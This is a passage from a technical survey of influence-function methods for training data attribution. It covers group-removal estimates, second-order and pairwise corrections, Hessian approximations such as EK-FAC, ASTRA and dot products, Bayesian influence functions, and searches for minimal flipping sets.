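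Koh and colleagues suggest that the estimate could serve as an approximate lower bound. If the estimate for clinic C had been −0.15, the hospital could have expected retraining to clear the patient too, but an estimate of −0.10 does not settle whether it would. The bound is only a pattern seen in experiments. It fails for groups whose removal lowers a query's loss, and the mathematical analysis includes counterexamples in which the estimate has the wrong sign.

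### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also studied two datasets with naturally occurring groups. In one of them, CDR, the labels come from 28 labelling functions, which are rules that either label a text or abstain. Each function's group consists of the texts it labelled. If several functions labelled the same text, the researchers included one copy per function and divided the text's weight equally among the copies.

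The estimated and actual effects on the overall test loss had a rank correlation of 1. Functions that labelled more texts had more influence, but more accurate functions did not. Class balance explains at least part of this. Each function gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that covers many texts shifts the balance between the classes. The model then does better on one class and worse on the other.

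The second dataset, MultiNLI, contains 392,702 pairs of sentences written with the help of 380 crowdworkers. The model sorts the pairs into three classes: the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing a worker's examples was lower, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre of the test texts. The model was also weak, with an accuracy of 50.4 per cent.

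In this dataset, the number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9 per cent of the total, and had a large negative influence. According to the appendix, these examples improved performance on fiction but lowered it on many other genres. The paper is inconsistent about the overall direction, because Koh and colleagues also write that retraining without the examples made performance worse. Most workers' examples helped on some genres and hurt on the others, so large effects can cancel in a total over the whole test set.

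### Correcting the parameter change

Of the two linear approximations in the additive estimate, Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improve the one for the parameter change by adding the next term of the series. Let p be the fraction of the data in the group S, and write Δ for the usual estimate of the parameter change, (1/n) H⁻¹ g_S. Here H is the Hessian of the average loss, while g_S and H_S are the group's summed gradients and Hessians. For removal, the new estimate is

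[(1 − 2p) Δ + (1/n) H⁻¹ H_S Δ] / (1 − p)².

The second term multiplies each member's curvature by the gradients of all the members, so the estimate is no longer additive. Computing the term requires one more solve with the Hessian, which raised the average running time on MNIST from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds per group.

The formula is easy to check for a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss. If the group supplies a share s of the curvature, the true change is Δ/(1 − s), and the formula gives Δ(1 − 2p + s)/(1 − p)². The two agree only when s = p, as is the case when the parameter is a mean. If the group is a tenth of the data but supplies 90 per cent of the curvature, the true change is 10Δ and the formula gives 2.1Δ. The correction therefore recovers little of the effect when a group contains nearly all the examples that determine a parameter.

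Basu, You and Feizi tested the formula with logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST. They measured the Pearson correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining for a misclassified query. For random groups containing half of MNIST, the correction raised the correlation by more than 55 per cent. For small random groups it made little difference. When they removed images of a single digit, the gain was at least 15 per cent at every group size, because such groups change the model more.

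A correlation can't exceed 1, so a gain of 55 per cent means the uncorrected correlation was at most about 0.65. Koh and colleagues report much higher correlations, though they removed at most a quarter of the data and used rank correlation. Another likely reason for the difference is that Basu, You and Feizi computed a separate correlation for each group size, so differences in size couldn't raise it.

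The correction did not carry over to neural networks. When between 10 and 50 per cent of the data was removed for an MNIST network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results, although the corrected one did marginally better. Adding terms to the series can't help if retraining ends at a different minimum, because the formula describes a path that starts at the original minimum.

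Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their estimates not with retraining but with the PBRF, which stays near the trained parameters. They split the removed group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients and estimate the parameter change from each cluster. They then choose a multiplier for each change by minimizing an objective that subtracts the removed examples' curvature. Minimizing the same objective over all parameter changes, instead of only combinations of these two, would give the Newton step with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

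For each of three models, they removed 100 random groups of equal size and predicted the changes in loss on 100 queries. The additive estimate already ranked the groups accurately, and the correction mainly improved the predicted magnitudes. They measured this improvement with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls as the squared errors grow. A single multiplier for the whole group's change gave a higher R² than the additive estimate in all three models, and separate multipliers for the two clusters raised it further. With 30 per cent of the data removed from a logistic regression on Dogfish, the median R² rose from 0.891 with one multiplier to 0.945 with two. For a ResNet-9 image classifier with 1 per cent removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. These results support using the additive estimate to rank random groups in a network, but only for changes close to the existing model.

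They also found that, among groups of equal size, those whose members had more widely spread influence scores tended to have larger errors. The spread doesn't bound the error, but it can be measured without retraining and can help decide which groups to check by retraining.

### Correcting the target's response

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues improve the other approximation. They keep the usual parameter change Δ and expand the target f, the quantity of interest, to second order:

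estimated effect of removal = ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_f Δ,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. Since Δ is the sum of the members' separate changes Δᵢ, the correction splits into pairs:

Δᵀ H_f Δ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Δᵢᵀ H_f Δⱼ.

The sum also pairs each example with itself. If H_f has no negative eigenvalues, a pair contributes a positive amount when its two examples move the parameters in similar directions, as measured by their effect on the target, and a negative amount when the directions oppose each other.

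In logistic regression, a pair's term is the product of the two prediction errors and a measure of how similar the inputs are. The error is the predicted probability minus the label, so it is negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for examples labelled 0. The term for two similar inputs is therefore positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. In image classifiers too, the average terms were lowest for visually similar images from different classes and highest for images from the same class.

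Koh and colleagues had already tried a related remedy in 2019. They used the influence function to estimate the new parameters, then computed the loss at those parameters instead of approximating it by a straight line. This reduced the errors for test loss but didn't help much for self-loss. The pairwise formula is a quadratic approximation of that procedure that also lets one see which examples interact.

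Heo and colleagues tested their formula on six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST
- networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (images of clothing), and on Concrete and Parkinsons (two regression datasets)
- ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

For each combination, they formed 50 groups, each consisting of a random example and the 399 others whose model outputs were most similar to its own. The groups for Concrete, a small dataset, had 100 members. For each group, they then retrained the model from scratch without it and measured the change in average test loss.

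The additive estimate's rank correlation ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder settings. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, up to 0.67 above the additive estimate's. Adding Basu, You and Feizi's correction instead gave unstable results, and using both was either about as good as the pairwise term alone or much worse. All the groups in a setting were the same size, so size can't explain the correlations.

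This method may work especially well for the average test loss. A model that generalises well is close to a minimum of that loss, where the gradient is small and the curvature accounts for more of the change. The gain could be smaller for a single query, whose loss may still have a steep gradient.

The formula also can't fix an error in the estimated parameter change, Δ, whatever the dataset. If the target is linear in the parameters, as a linear model's prediction is, H_f is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate keeps the entire error in Δ. If the target is curved, the correction uses the same Δ, so it can't repair a Δ that is too small.

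More flexible methods learn interactions from retraining results. A datamodel is a statistical model that predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its training set. Linear datamodels give every example a fixed contribution, while *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a compact way to represent interactions among many examples. *ProxySPEX* (2025) used non-linear datamodels of CIFAR-10 to identify both redundancy among very similar images and interactions between images of different classes, consistent with the pattern in the pairwise terms. These methods need many retrained models, whereas the pairwise formula needs only one trained model.

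### Removal and addition

The additive estimate understates the effect of removing near-duplicates and overstates the effect of adding them. Papers often describe only one of these cases. For example, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) says that additive scores over-count near-duplicates, which is true of adding them but not of removing them.

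The nine identical rows from the mathematical analysis show the difference. Their feature has the weight 0.9, and the total curvature is 10. Removing k of the rows lowers the weight by 0.1k/(10 − k), while adding k more copies raises it by 0.1k/(10 + k). The additive estimate is 0.1k/10 in both cases, apart from the sign. The table shows the results for k = 9, together with the loss on a query with x = 1 and y = 1:

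| Change to the data | Quantity | Actual change | Additive estimate | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nine rows | Weight | −0.900 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| Remove nine rows | Query loss | +0.495 | +0.009 | +0.013 |
| Add nine copies | Weight | +0.047 | +0.090 | +0.090 |
| Add nine copies | Query loss | −0.0036 | −0.0090 | −0.0050 |

For addition, the pairwise formula reverses the sign of the linear term but not of the correction. In the last row, this makes the estimate much more accurate. The query loss starts at only 0.005, so the additive estimate predicts an impossible negative loss, and the correction raises the prediction to just above zero. For removal, the correction has the right sign but barely changes the estimate, because the estimated change in the weight is a tenth of the true one. With the true change of −0.9, the same quadratic formula would give exactly +0.495.

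Heo and colleagues argue that the pairwise term captures the diminishing returns of removing redundant harmful examples. This is true of the target's response, since each further step towards the minimum of a loss brings less benefit. But the parameter change grows with each removal, so removing the last of several near-duplicates moves the model more than removing the first. The formula doesn't include this growth.

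The same contrast appears when uncertainty is measured instead of loss. Tailor and colleagues define a group's information loss as the increase in uncertainty about a query when the group is removed from the full dataset. Its information gain is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. Suppose the dataset consists of nine noisy measurements of the same quantity, and the noise and the prior both have variance 1. For all nine together, both measures are ½ ln 10, or 1.15. The nine separate losses sum to only 0.47, because each measurement adds little to the other eight. The nine separate gains sum to 3.12, because each measurement is counted as if it were the first.

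### Choosing data for fine-tuning

Selecting training data means adding examples to a set, so picking those with the highest scores tends to make the set redundant. Heo and colleagues first tested this on small networks that learn MNIST and FashionMNIST. From a pool of 5,000 images, they selected sets of 500 to 5,000 and trained a new network on each. Small sets selected by additive scores came mostly from a few classes. They produced worse networks than random selections did, because a network can't learn to recognise classes that are missing from its training data.

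Their own method chooses one example at a time. It scores each candidate by combining the candidate's ordinary influence, its pairwise terms with the examples already chosen, and its term with itself. The pairwise terms lower the scores of candidates whose effect would be similar to that of earlier choices. The method's selections covered the classes about as evenly as random ones, and networks trained on them performed better than networks trained on any of the alternatives tested.

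They then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The pool contained about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. They first fine-tuned the model on random examples, then computed gradients and selected 13,534 examples, 5 per cent of the pool, for each of seven tasks. They fine-tuned the original model separately on each selection. The table gives average test scores over five runs. LESS is an earlier method that ranks examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the task's.

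| Task | Additive influence | LESS | Random | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 19.35 | 41.83 | 46.75 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 20.63 | 8.82 | 24.65 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 88.72 | 90.11 | 90.03 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 48.66 | 62.11 | 56.46 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.38 | 77.40 | 77.50 | 79.39 |
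| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 69.52 | 71.19 | 69.85 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 76.92 | 76.73 | 75.76 | 79.87 |
| Average | 57.31 | 61.17 | 63.00 | 66.85 |

Additive influence and the new method used the same gradients and differed only in the pairwise term, so the comparison isolates that term's contribution. The extra selection step took about 50 seconds of compute time per task. However, the experiment tests how useful the selected examples are, not how accurately the formula predicts their effect. The formula describes adding examples to an existing training set, whereas the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples alone.

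Much of the gap between additive and random selection comes from GSM8K. Without that task, the averages are 63.64 for additive influence, 65.71 for random selection and 69.21 for the method with the pairwise term. On GSM8K, close similarity to the task was also more useful than diversity. Two methods that picked examples with similar text representations scored about 58, more than five points above the pairwise method. Heo and colleagues suspect this is because GSM8K's problems are short and very similar.

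## Experiments that vary the Hessian approximation

For all but the smallest networks, researchers have to decide how much computing time to spend on a better approximation of the Hessian. A more accurate approximation does not necessarily give better attribution, because the influence formula assumes a single minimum and a small change in the training examples' weights. Neither assumption holds when a network is retrained on half its data, so computing the formula more precisely could fail to improve its prediction of the outcome.

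### Five versions of the same matrix

Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for the exact Hessian. The networks classify images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, with 1,617 images for training and 179 as queries. All of them use tanh as the activation function, which, unlike ReLU, also adds curvature inside each layer's block of the Hessian. The researchers varied the training length, the number of layers and the number of units per layer, and computed influence scores with five matrices, from the most to the least exact:

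1. the Hessian
2. the GGN, which drops the network's own curvature
3. the GGN with only one block per layer
4. EK-FAC
5. K-FAC

Each matrix simplifies the one before it, so comparing consecutive matrices shows how much accuracy is lost with each simplification. For the LDS, the researchers retrained about 5,000 networks per setting, enough to average out most of the retraining noise.

They measured the error of an approximate matrix Ĥ by multiplying its inverse by a training gradient v and then by the exact Hessian, which should give back v:

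error = average of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖² over the training gradients.

A perfect inverse has an error of 0.

The Hessian's LDS was about the same as the GGN's or higher, and the LDS then fell with each further simplification, except at 10 epochs, where EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact blocks. Longer training lowered the errors, raised the LDS until it levelled off, and reduced the differences between the five methods. Adding layers raised the errors, lowered the LDS, and increased the differences between methods, while width made little difference.

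The exact Hessian's lead at 10 epochs is surprising because Hong and colleagues used no damping, and the Hessian of a barely trained network can have negative eigenvalues, which are the usual reason for preferring the GGN.

### Matrix error and lost LDS

The table divides the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC among the four simplifications. In each cell, the first number is that simplification's percentage of the added matrix error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

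| Network | Hessian to GGN | GGN to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 16 units, 10 epochs | 3.5 / 71.6 | 6.7 / 13.1 | 29.6 / −2.3 | 60.2 / 17.6 |
| 8 layers of 16 units, 100 epochs | 2.6 / 19.4 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 58.1 / 24.0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units, 1,000 epochs | 0.04 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 41.0 / 39.2 |
| 4 layers of 16 units, 100 epochs | 0.2 / 39.7 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 |
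| 1 layer of 16 units, 100 epochs | 0.1 / 11.7 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 64.8 / 45.6 |
| 1 layer of 32 units, 100 epochs | 1.3 / 11.8 | 19.9 / 47.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 | 69.7 / 30.9 |
| 1 layer of 64 units, 100 epochs | 3.8 / 18.6 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 20.8 | 35.4 / 35.2 |
| 1 layer of 128 units, 100 epochs | 9.2 / 14.5 | 19.9 / 42.8 | 26.2 / 10.5 | 44.8 / 32.2 |

The paper's text describes the 71.6 as percentage points, but the four LDS figures for each network add up to 100, so they are shares of the total drop in LDS. If the LDS had fallen by 0.10 between the Hessian and K-FAC, replacing the Hessian with the GGN would account for about 0.07 of that. The shares don't show how large the total drop was, and it was smaller after long training, when the methods had converged.

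At 10 epochs, switching to the GGN caused 3.5 per cent of the error but 71.6 per cent of the lost LDS. Hong and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a feature of early training. However, in the four-layer network after 100 epochs, the switch still caused nearly 40 per cent of the lost LDS and only 0.2 per cent of the error. Its share of the lost LDS was larger than its share of the error in all eight networks.

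The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC replaces the measured curvatures with products of eigenvalues. According to the abstract, this step causes most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality. It caused more than half the error in five of the eight networks, but no more than 46 per cent of the lost LDS in any network.

The mismatch arises partly because the error measure includes mistakes that don't affect a ranking. Halving every entry of the Hessian gives an error of 1 but only doubles all the scores. In the two-parameter model from the mathematical analysis, with H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], dropping the off-diagonal entries gives a smaller error, 0.81, but moves example b from second place to last. The measure also penalizes underestimated curvature much more than overestimated curvature. An approximation that makes the curvature in some direction ten times too small has an error there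 of (10 − 1)² = 81, while one that makes it ten times too large has an error of only (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A few directions with badly underestimated curvature can therefore dominate the total.

The individual shares are probably noisy. In the four networks with one layer, the share of the lost LDS due to dropping the links between layers goes from 8.8 per cent to 47.3, then 25.4, then 42.8 with each doubling of the width. Nothing in the theory predicts this rise and fall. Hong and colleagues also report considerable uncertainty for short training and for deep networks, and the 71.6 per cent comes from a deep network that was trained only briefly.

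### Why depth makes the approximations worse

Hong and colleagues measured several properties of the matrices to explain these patterns. The part of the Hessian that the GGN leaves out shrank sharply during training, but was larger in deeper networks. The links between layers also grew strongly with depth. This weakens the argument that a classifier's layers are nearly independent. The proof of that argument doesn't cover deep networks.

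They also compared the leading eigenvectors of the exact blocks with those of K-FAC. The overlap fell as the number of layers grew. Because EK-FAC uses the same eigenvectors as K-FAC, its correction can't repair this part of the error. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that EK-FAC is much more accurate than the iterative solver LiSSA for large models, but its proof assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exactly right, an assumption these measurements contradict.

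### Limits of the small-network experiments

These networks are tiny, and none is a convolutional network or a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Very wide networks behave almost linearly, so replacing the Hessian with the GGN might cause less error for them.

Another limitation is that the researchers tried only one threshold for the pseudo-inverse, 0.0001, and no damping. Strong damping should narrow the gaps between the methods, because it moves all of them towards a plain dot product of gradients. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* found that small changes in such settings can alter the LDS a lot, and that the best values differ between datasets and models. A single threshold may therefore favour the Hessian over K-FAC, or the reverse. That paper also found that training the scored model for longer can lower the LDS, whereas the digit networks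 improved with training.

### ASTRA

ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, tests the same question on larger networks, for which nobody can compute the exact Hessian. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it with an iterative solver. Write G̃ for the GGN of a random batch, P for the EK-FAC matrix and v for the query's gradient. Each iteration is

u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)u − v].

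Without the factor (P + λI)⁻¹, this is LiSSA. That factor rescales each direction by its approximate curvature, so the solver can take large steps in flat directions and small ones in steep ones. If u starts at zero and α = 1, the first iteration gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later iterations remove the errors from treating layers separately and from splitting each block into two small matrices. They don't restore the curvature that the GGN leaves out, because they solve a system that uses the damped GGN.

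Suppose the steepest direction has curvature 100, the flattest has zero curvature, and λ = 0.01. LiSSA then needs about 23,000 iterations to remove 90 per cent of the error in the flat direction. If P has the right eigenvectors and estimates every damped curvature to within a factor of two, the rescaled solver with α = 0.5 needs at most nine. Real approximations are less accurate and random batches require smaller steps, so Wang and colleagues ran 200 to 300 iterations.

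They compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at the same damping in seven settings:

- four-layer networks on Concrete and Parkinsons (two regression datasets), MNIST and FashionMNIST
- a similar network trained for only three epochs on FashionMNIST with 30 per cent of the labels randomised
- ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on 3,072 images from CIFAR-10
- the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia

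To measure the LDS, they trained between 1,000 and 10,000 models per setting. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings with scores from a single network, and often about 0.6 when they averaged scores over several networks.

The gain was largest for ResNet-9, where the LDS of the averaged scores rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes two extra assumptions about convolutional layers, so there was more error to correct. For the ordinary network on FashionMNIST, the more accurate inverse made a much clearer difference after averaging than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training was the main obstacle there, and that a more accurate inverse can't help much until averaging has reduced that randomness.

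ASTRA also improved SOURCE, the method that follows the training path in segments. More accurately computing the inverse within each segment raised the LDS, but the researchers found no evidence that improving the factor for later segments helped.

ASTRA repeats most of its extra computation for every query. For GPT-2, each query takes 300 iterations with 16 passages each, or about one pass over the training set. This is modest for a few queries on a large dataset, since finding the most influential examples already requires computing the gradient of every training example, but it adds up over thousands of queries.

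### The importance of flat directions

Wang and colleagues also examined which directions account for the gain. Using the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks with a small damping of 0.0001, they kept only the part of the solution in directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001 by factors of ten. Keeping only the steeper directions clearly lowered the LDS. As LiSSA ran, the steep directions converged early, but the LDS continued to rise as the flatter ones converged.

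This may explain why LiSSA has done badly in some published comparisons, occasionally worse than a plain dot product. If LiSSA stops early, it loses the directions that matter most here. It was also difficult to tune. Its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, while 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all of them.

The result also makes the untested threshold in the digit experiments more concerning, because that threshold removes the flattest directions altogether. But the two studies used different networks, so a curvature of 0.0001 may not mean the same thing in both.

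### Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix

The approximation that needs the least computation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training gradient. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that it can be better than more elaborate approximations. They point out that an inverse Hessian for a deep network needs heavy damping anyway, and that its numerical errors are hard to assess. Many applications also need only the sign of an influence, to separate harmful examples from helpful ones.

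The first experiments used two small artificial datasets containing some wrong labels. In a logistic regression, dot products and influence scores agreed almost perfectly. In a three-layer network, the dot products still separated the mislabelled points from the correctly labelled ones, but the influence scores did not.

They then trained ResNet-34, a larger convolutional network, on photographs with real labelling mistakes. They used each method to identify the 5 per cent of training images that seemed to harm validation performance most, then removed those images and retrained. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent for three of their five datasets and for all five together. The ensemble averages dot products over five copies of the network, made by randomly switching off up to 1 per cent of its parameters.

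| Method | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong labels | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images removed | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| EK-FAC | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| LiSSA | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| Dot product | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| Dot product, ensemble | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

The dot product had a higher average than EK-FAC and LiSSA, although LiSSA did better on two of the five datasets. The dot product was also more than 100 times as fast as either, and more than 800 times as fast as EK-FAC on Animal-10N.

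Yang and colleagues accept that the dot product may get the size of an influence wrong. They also expect it to fail when a network has not been trained long enough for its gradients to point in a stable direction.

### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by measuring how losses vary together near the trained parameters. Give each training example a weight βᵢ and consider a probability distribution over parameters proportional to

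exp(−Σ βᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)) × prior(θ).

This distribution favours parameters that fit the data well. Increasing βᵢ makes parameters with a high loss on zᵢ less likely. If the quantity of interest f also tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. Differentiating the average gives

dE[f]/dβᵢ = −Cov(L(zᵢ, θ), f(θ)),

with the covariance taken at the original weights. No Hessian appears in this formula.

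The nine identical rows from the mathematical analysis can be used to check the method. With the penalty as the prior, the feature's weight has a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and variance 0.1. The covariance between one row's loss and the weight is −0.01, so the method estimates that removing a row lowers the weight by 0.01, which matches the influence function's estimate. Like the influence function, the method underestimates the effect of removing the whole group. It adds the rows' covariances, which gives −0.09 for all nine rows when the true change is −0.9.

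For neural networks, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses a prior that keeps the parameters near their trained values, much as damping does. The method starts from the trained network and repeatedly takes a small gradient step, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. It records the losses of the training examples and queries at each step, then computes the covariances between them. This works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. When the loss isn't quadratic, the covariance also includes effects that the Hessian can't represent.

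The researchers measured the LDS for a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10. Their method roughly matched EK-FAC. It did slightly better when they scored and retrained on small parts of the dataset, and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on large parts. Both outperformed dot products and TRAK, although TRAK normally averages over several networks and used only one here.

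This comparison warrants caution. Scores varied a lot when the researchers repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds. The researchers suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effect of the examples. Part of the variation may come from their design. They trained only 100 networks per setting, apparently one for each subset, so they did not average out the retraining noise. They trained those networks for one epoch but computed the scores from a network trained for eight. They also used a damping of 0.00000001 for EK-FAC, which is practically none, while Wang and colleagues used 0.014 for their ResNet-9.

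The method did worse on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Even after a wide search of settings, its LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for dot products. The abstract's claim of "state-of-the-art results" on predicting retraining therefore applies at most to the image experiments. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's distribution. They note that nobody yet knows how to choose the strength of the pull or the amount of noise, which affect both the quantity being estimated and the accuracy of the estimate.

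Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of queries. On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method. On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for 18 queries and 400 training passages. EK-FAC first has to process a large sample of text and decompose matrices for every layer, which saves time overall only if there are enough queries. The researchers did no retraining at that scale, so the comparison shows only the difference in speed.

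### Do the simpler methods contradict the digit experiments?

The success of the dot product is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues measured something else. In their test, a method scores well if it finds images whose removal improves accuracy, and many of those images have wrong labels. The gradient of a wrongly labelled image tends to point against the gradients of similar images with correct labels, so a dot product can detect it without information about curvature. Harmful images with correct labels are harder to detect. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian in their test on handwritten digits, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful.

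Results on logistic regression are consistent with this distinction. The Hessian has an inverse there, and LiSSA should approach the right answer if it runs for long enough. Yang and colleagues used each method to choose which training labels to change as a defence against manipulated inputs, and LiSSA had no consistent advantage over the dot product. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy was 68.7 per cent with LiSSA and 77.3 per cent with the dot product. On JigsawToxicity, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, it was 73.3 per cent with LiSSA and 70.4 per cent with the dot product. LiSSA did slightly worse than the dot product on a dataset of bank customers. LiSSA may not have converged, or this defence may not reliably benefit from more accurate influence scores. In either case, the results are weak evidence about how much a correct Hessian helps to predict the effects of retraining.

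Experiments that did measure the LDS mostly agree. Exact matrices scored higher than EK-FAC in the digit networks, ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in larger ones, and EK-FAC scored higher than dot products on ResNet-9. On Pythia-14M, EK-FAC scored only 0.023 higher than dot products, and the reported standard deviations were above 0.1.

Like EK-FAC, Bayesian influence functions measure curvature, though by sampling, so the tie between the two methods on ResNet-9 doesn't show that curvature is unimportant either. EK-FAC is also a weak baseline for a convolutional network, as ASTRA's gain from 0.25 to 0.6 shows. A fairer test would compare the Bayesian method with ASTRA on the same networks, with the same amount of compute and several retraining runs per subset. It would also need larger models, because the largest network in any of these LDS experiments was GPT-2.

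## Searches for the smallest set that changes a result

A better Hessian makes influence scores more accurate, but it doesn't determine where to cut off the ranking. One way to set a cutoff is to choose a result in advance, such as a classifier's decision on a query, and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would change it. Any set whose removal would change the result is called a flipping set.

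Researchers can't find the smallest set that changes a result by trying every set, because there are too many. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that a dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion sets of four. Testing them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Researchers can instead use influence scores to choose which sets to try.

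### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a query a probability of 0.56 and accepts it because the probability is above 0.50. Each training example has a score, which is the estimated drop in that probability after removing the example. The three examples that support the decision most have scores of 0.030, 0.020 and 0.015. The table shows the probability that remains.

| Examples removed | Additive estimate | Actual, if effects are 1.5 times the estimates | Actual, if effects are 0.9 times the estimates |
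|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.502 |

According to the additive estimate, it takes three examples to change the decision. If the actual effects are 1.5 times as large as estimated, two are enough. If they are a tenth smaller, three are not quite enough.

Retraining the model once without the three examples shows whether removing them flips the decision. If it does, the smallest set that flips the decision has at most three examples, however inaccurate the scores were. If it doesn't, the retraining rules out only that set of three, out of about 167 billion in a dataset of 10,000 examples.

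### Robustness of statistical conclusions

Broderick and colleagues developed this kind of search for economics, where a study's conclusion often depends on the sign or statistical significance of one coefficient. Their metric is the smallest share of observations whose removal would change that conclusion. To approximate it, they compute every observation's influence on the coefficient and add up the scores, largest first, until the predicted change is large enough. They then repeat the analysis without those observations. For questions about significance, the score also includes the observation's effect on the standard error.

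One example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,561 households. Access to credit appeared to lower business profits by 4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95, meaning that removing it was predicted to raise the estimate by that amount, enough to make it positive. Removing it did change the estimate to +0.40, with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant increase in profits.

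The squared standard error is roughly the sum of the squared scores, so that single household accounted for about 70 per cent of it. But a small set can flip a result without such an outlier. If the scores follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1 per cent of observations shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, where σ is the standard error multiplied by √N and N is the number of observations. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96σ/√N, which is 0.020σ for 10,000 observations and 0.002σ for a million. The shift from removing 1 per cent doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so a conclusion can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the data, even if the model is correct and no observation is unusual.

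Repeating the analysis usually confirmed the predicted change, but not always. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, the scores predicted that removing 381 people would turn a significant improvement in self-reported health into a significant decline. The decline estimated without those people was not significant (−0.043, with a standard error of 0.024).

Sometimes all the scores in the required direction add up to less than the required change. Broderick and colleagues take this to mean only that no small set would be enough, because the estimate is unreliable for large sets. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the metric to gene activity, adds that a result that survives losing so many observations does not raise this kind of robustness concern anyway.

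### Data support for image classifiers

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, asked the same question about image classifiers. They called the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes a prediction that prediction's data support. They estimated the data support of 300 test images using linear datamodels, which they fitted to the outputs of many networks trained on random subsets of the data. When they retrained without the estimated sets, the prediction changed for about 90 per cent of the images, compared with 60 per cent for sets chosen by simpler methods, including influence functions.

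They also removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in five ways, and compared the predicted and actual changes in output. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.98. Pooling sets of such different sizes probably raised this correlation, as in the group experiments on logistic regression.

The size of the random subsets affected which images the datamodels identified. In one case, subsets containing 10 per cent of the data revealed a group of near-duplicates that subsets containing 50 per cent had missed. The larger subsets may have missed it because very few networks were trained without the whole group. If a query has ten near-duplicates in the training data, a random half omits all ten about once in a thousand draws, while a random tenth omits them all in 35 per cent of draws.

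### Two algorithms for text classifiers

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) searched with influence functions instead of datamodels. They used logistic regression on five text datasets, representing each text either by word counts or by the fixed outputs of the language model BERT.

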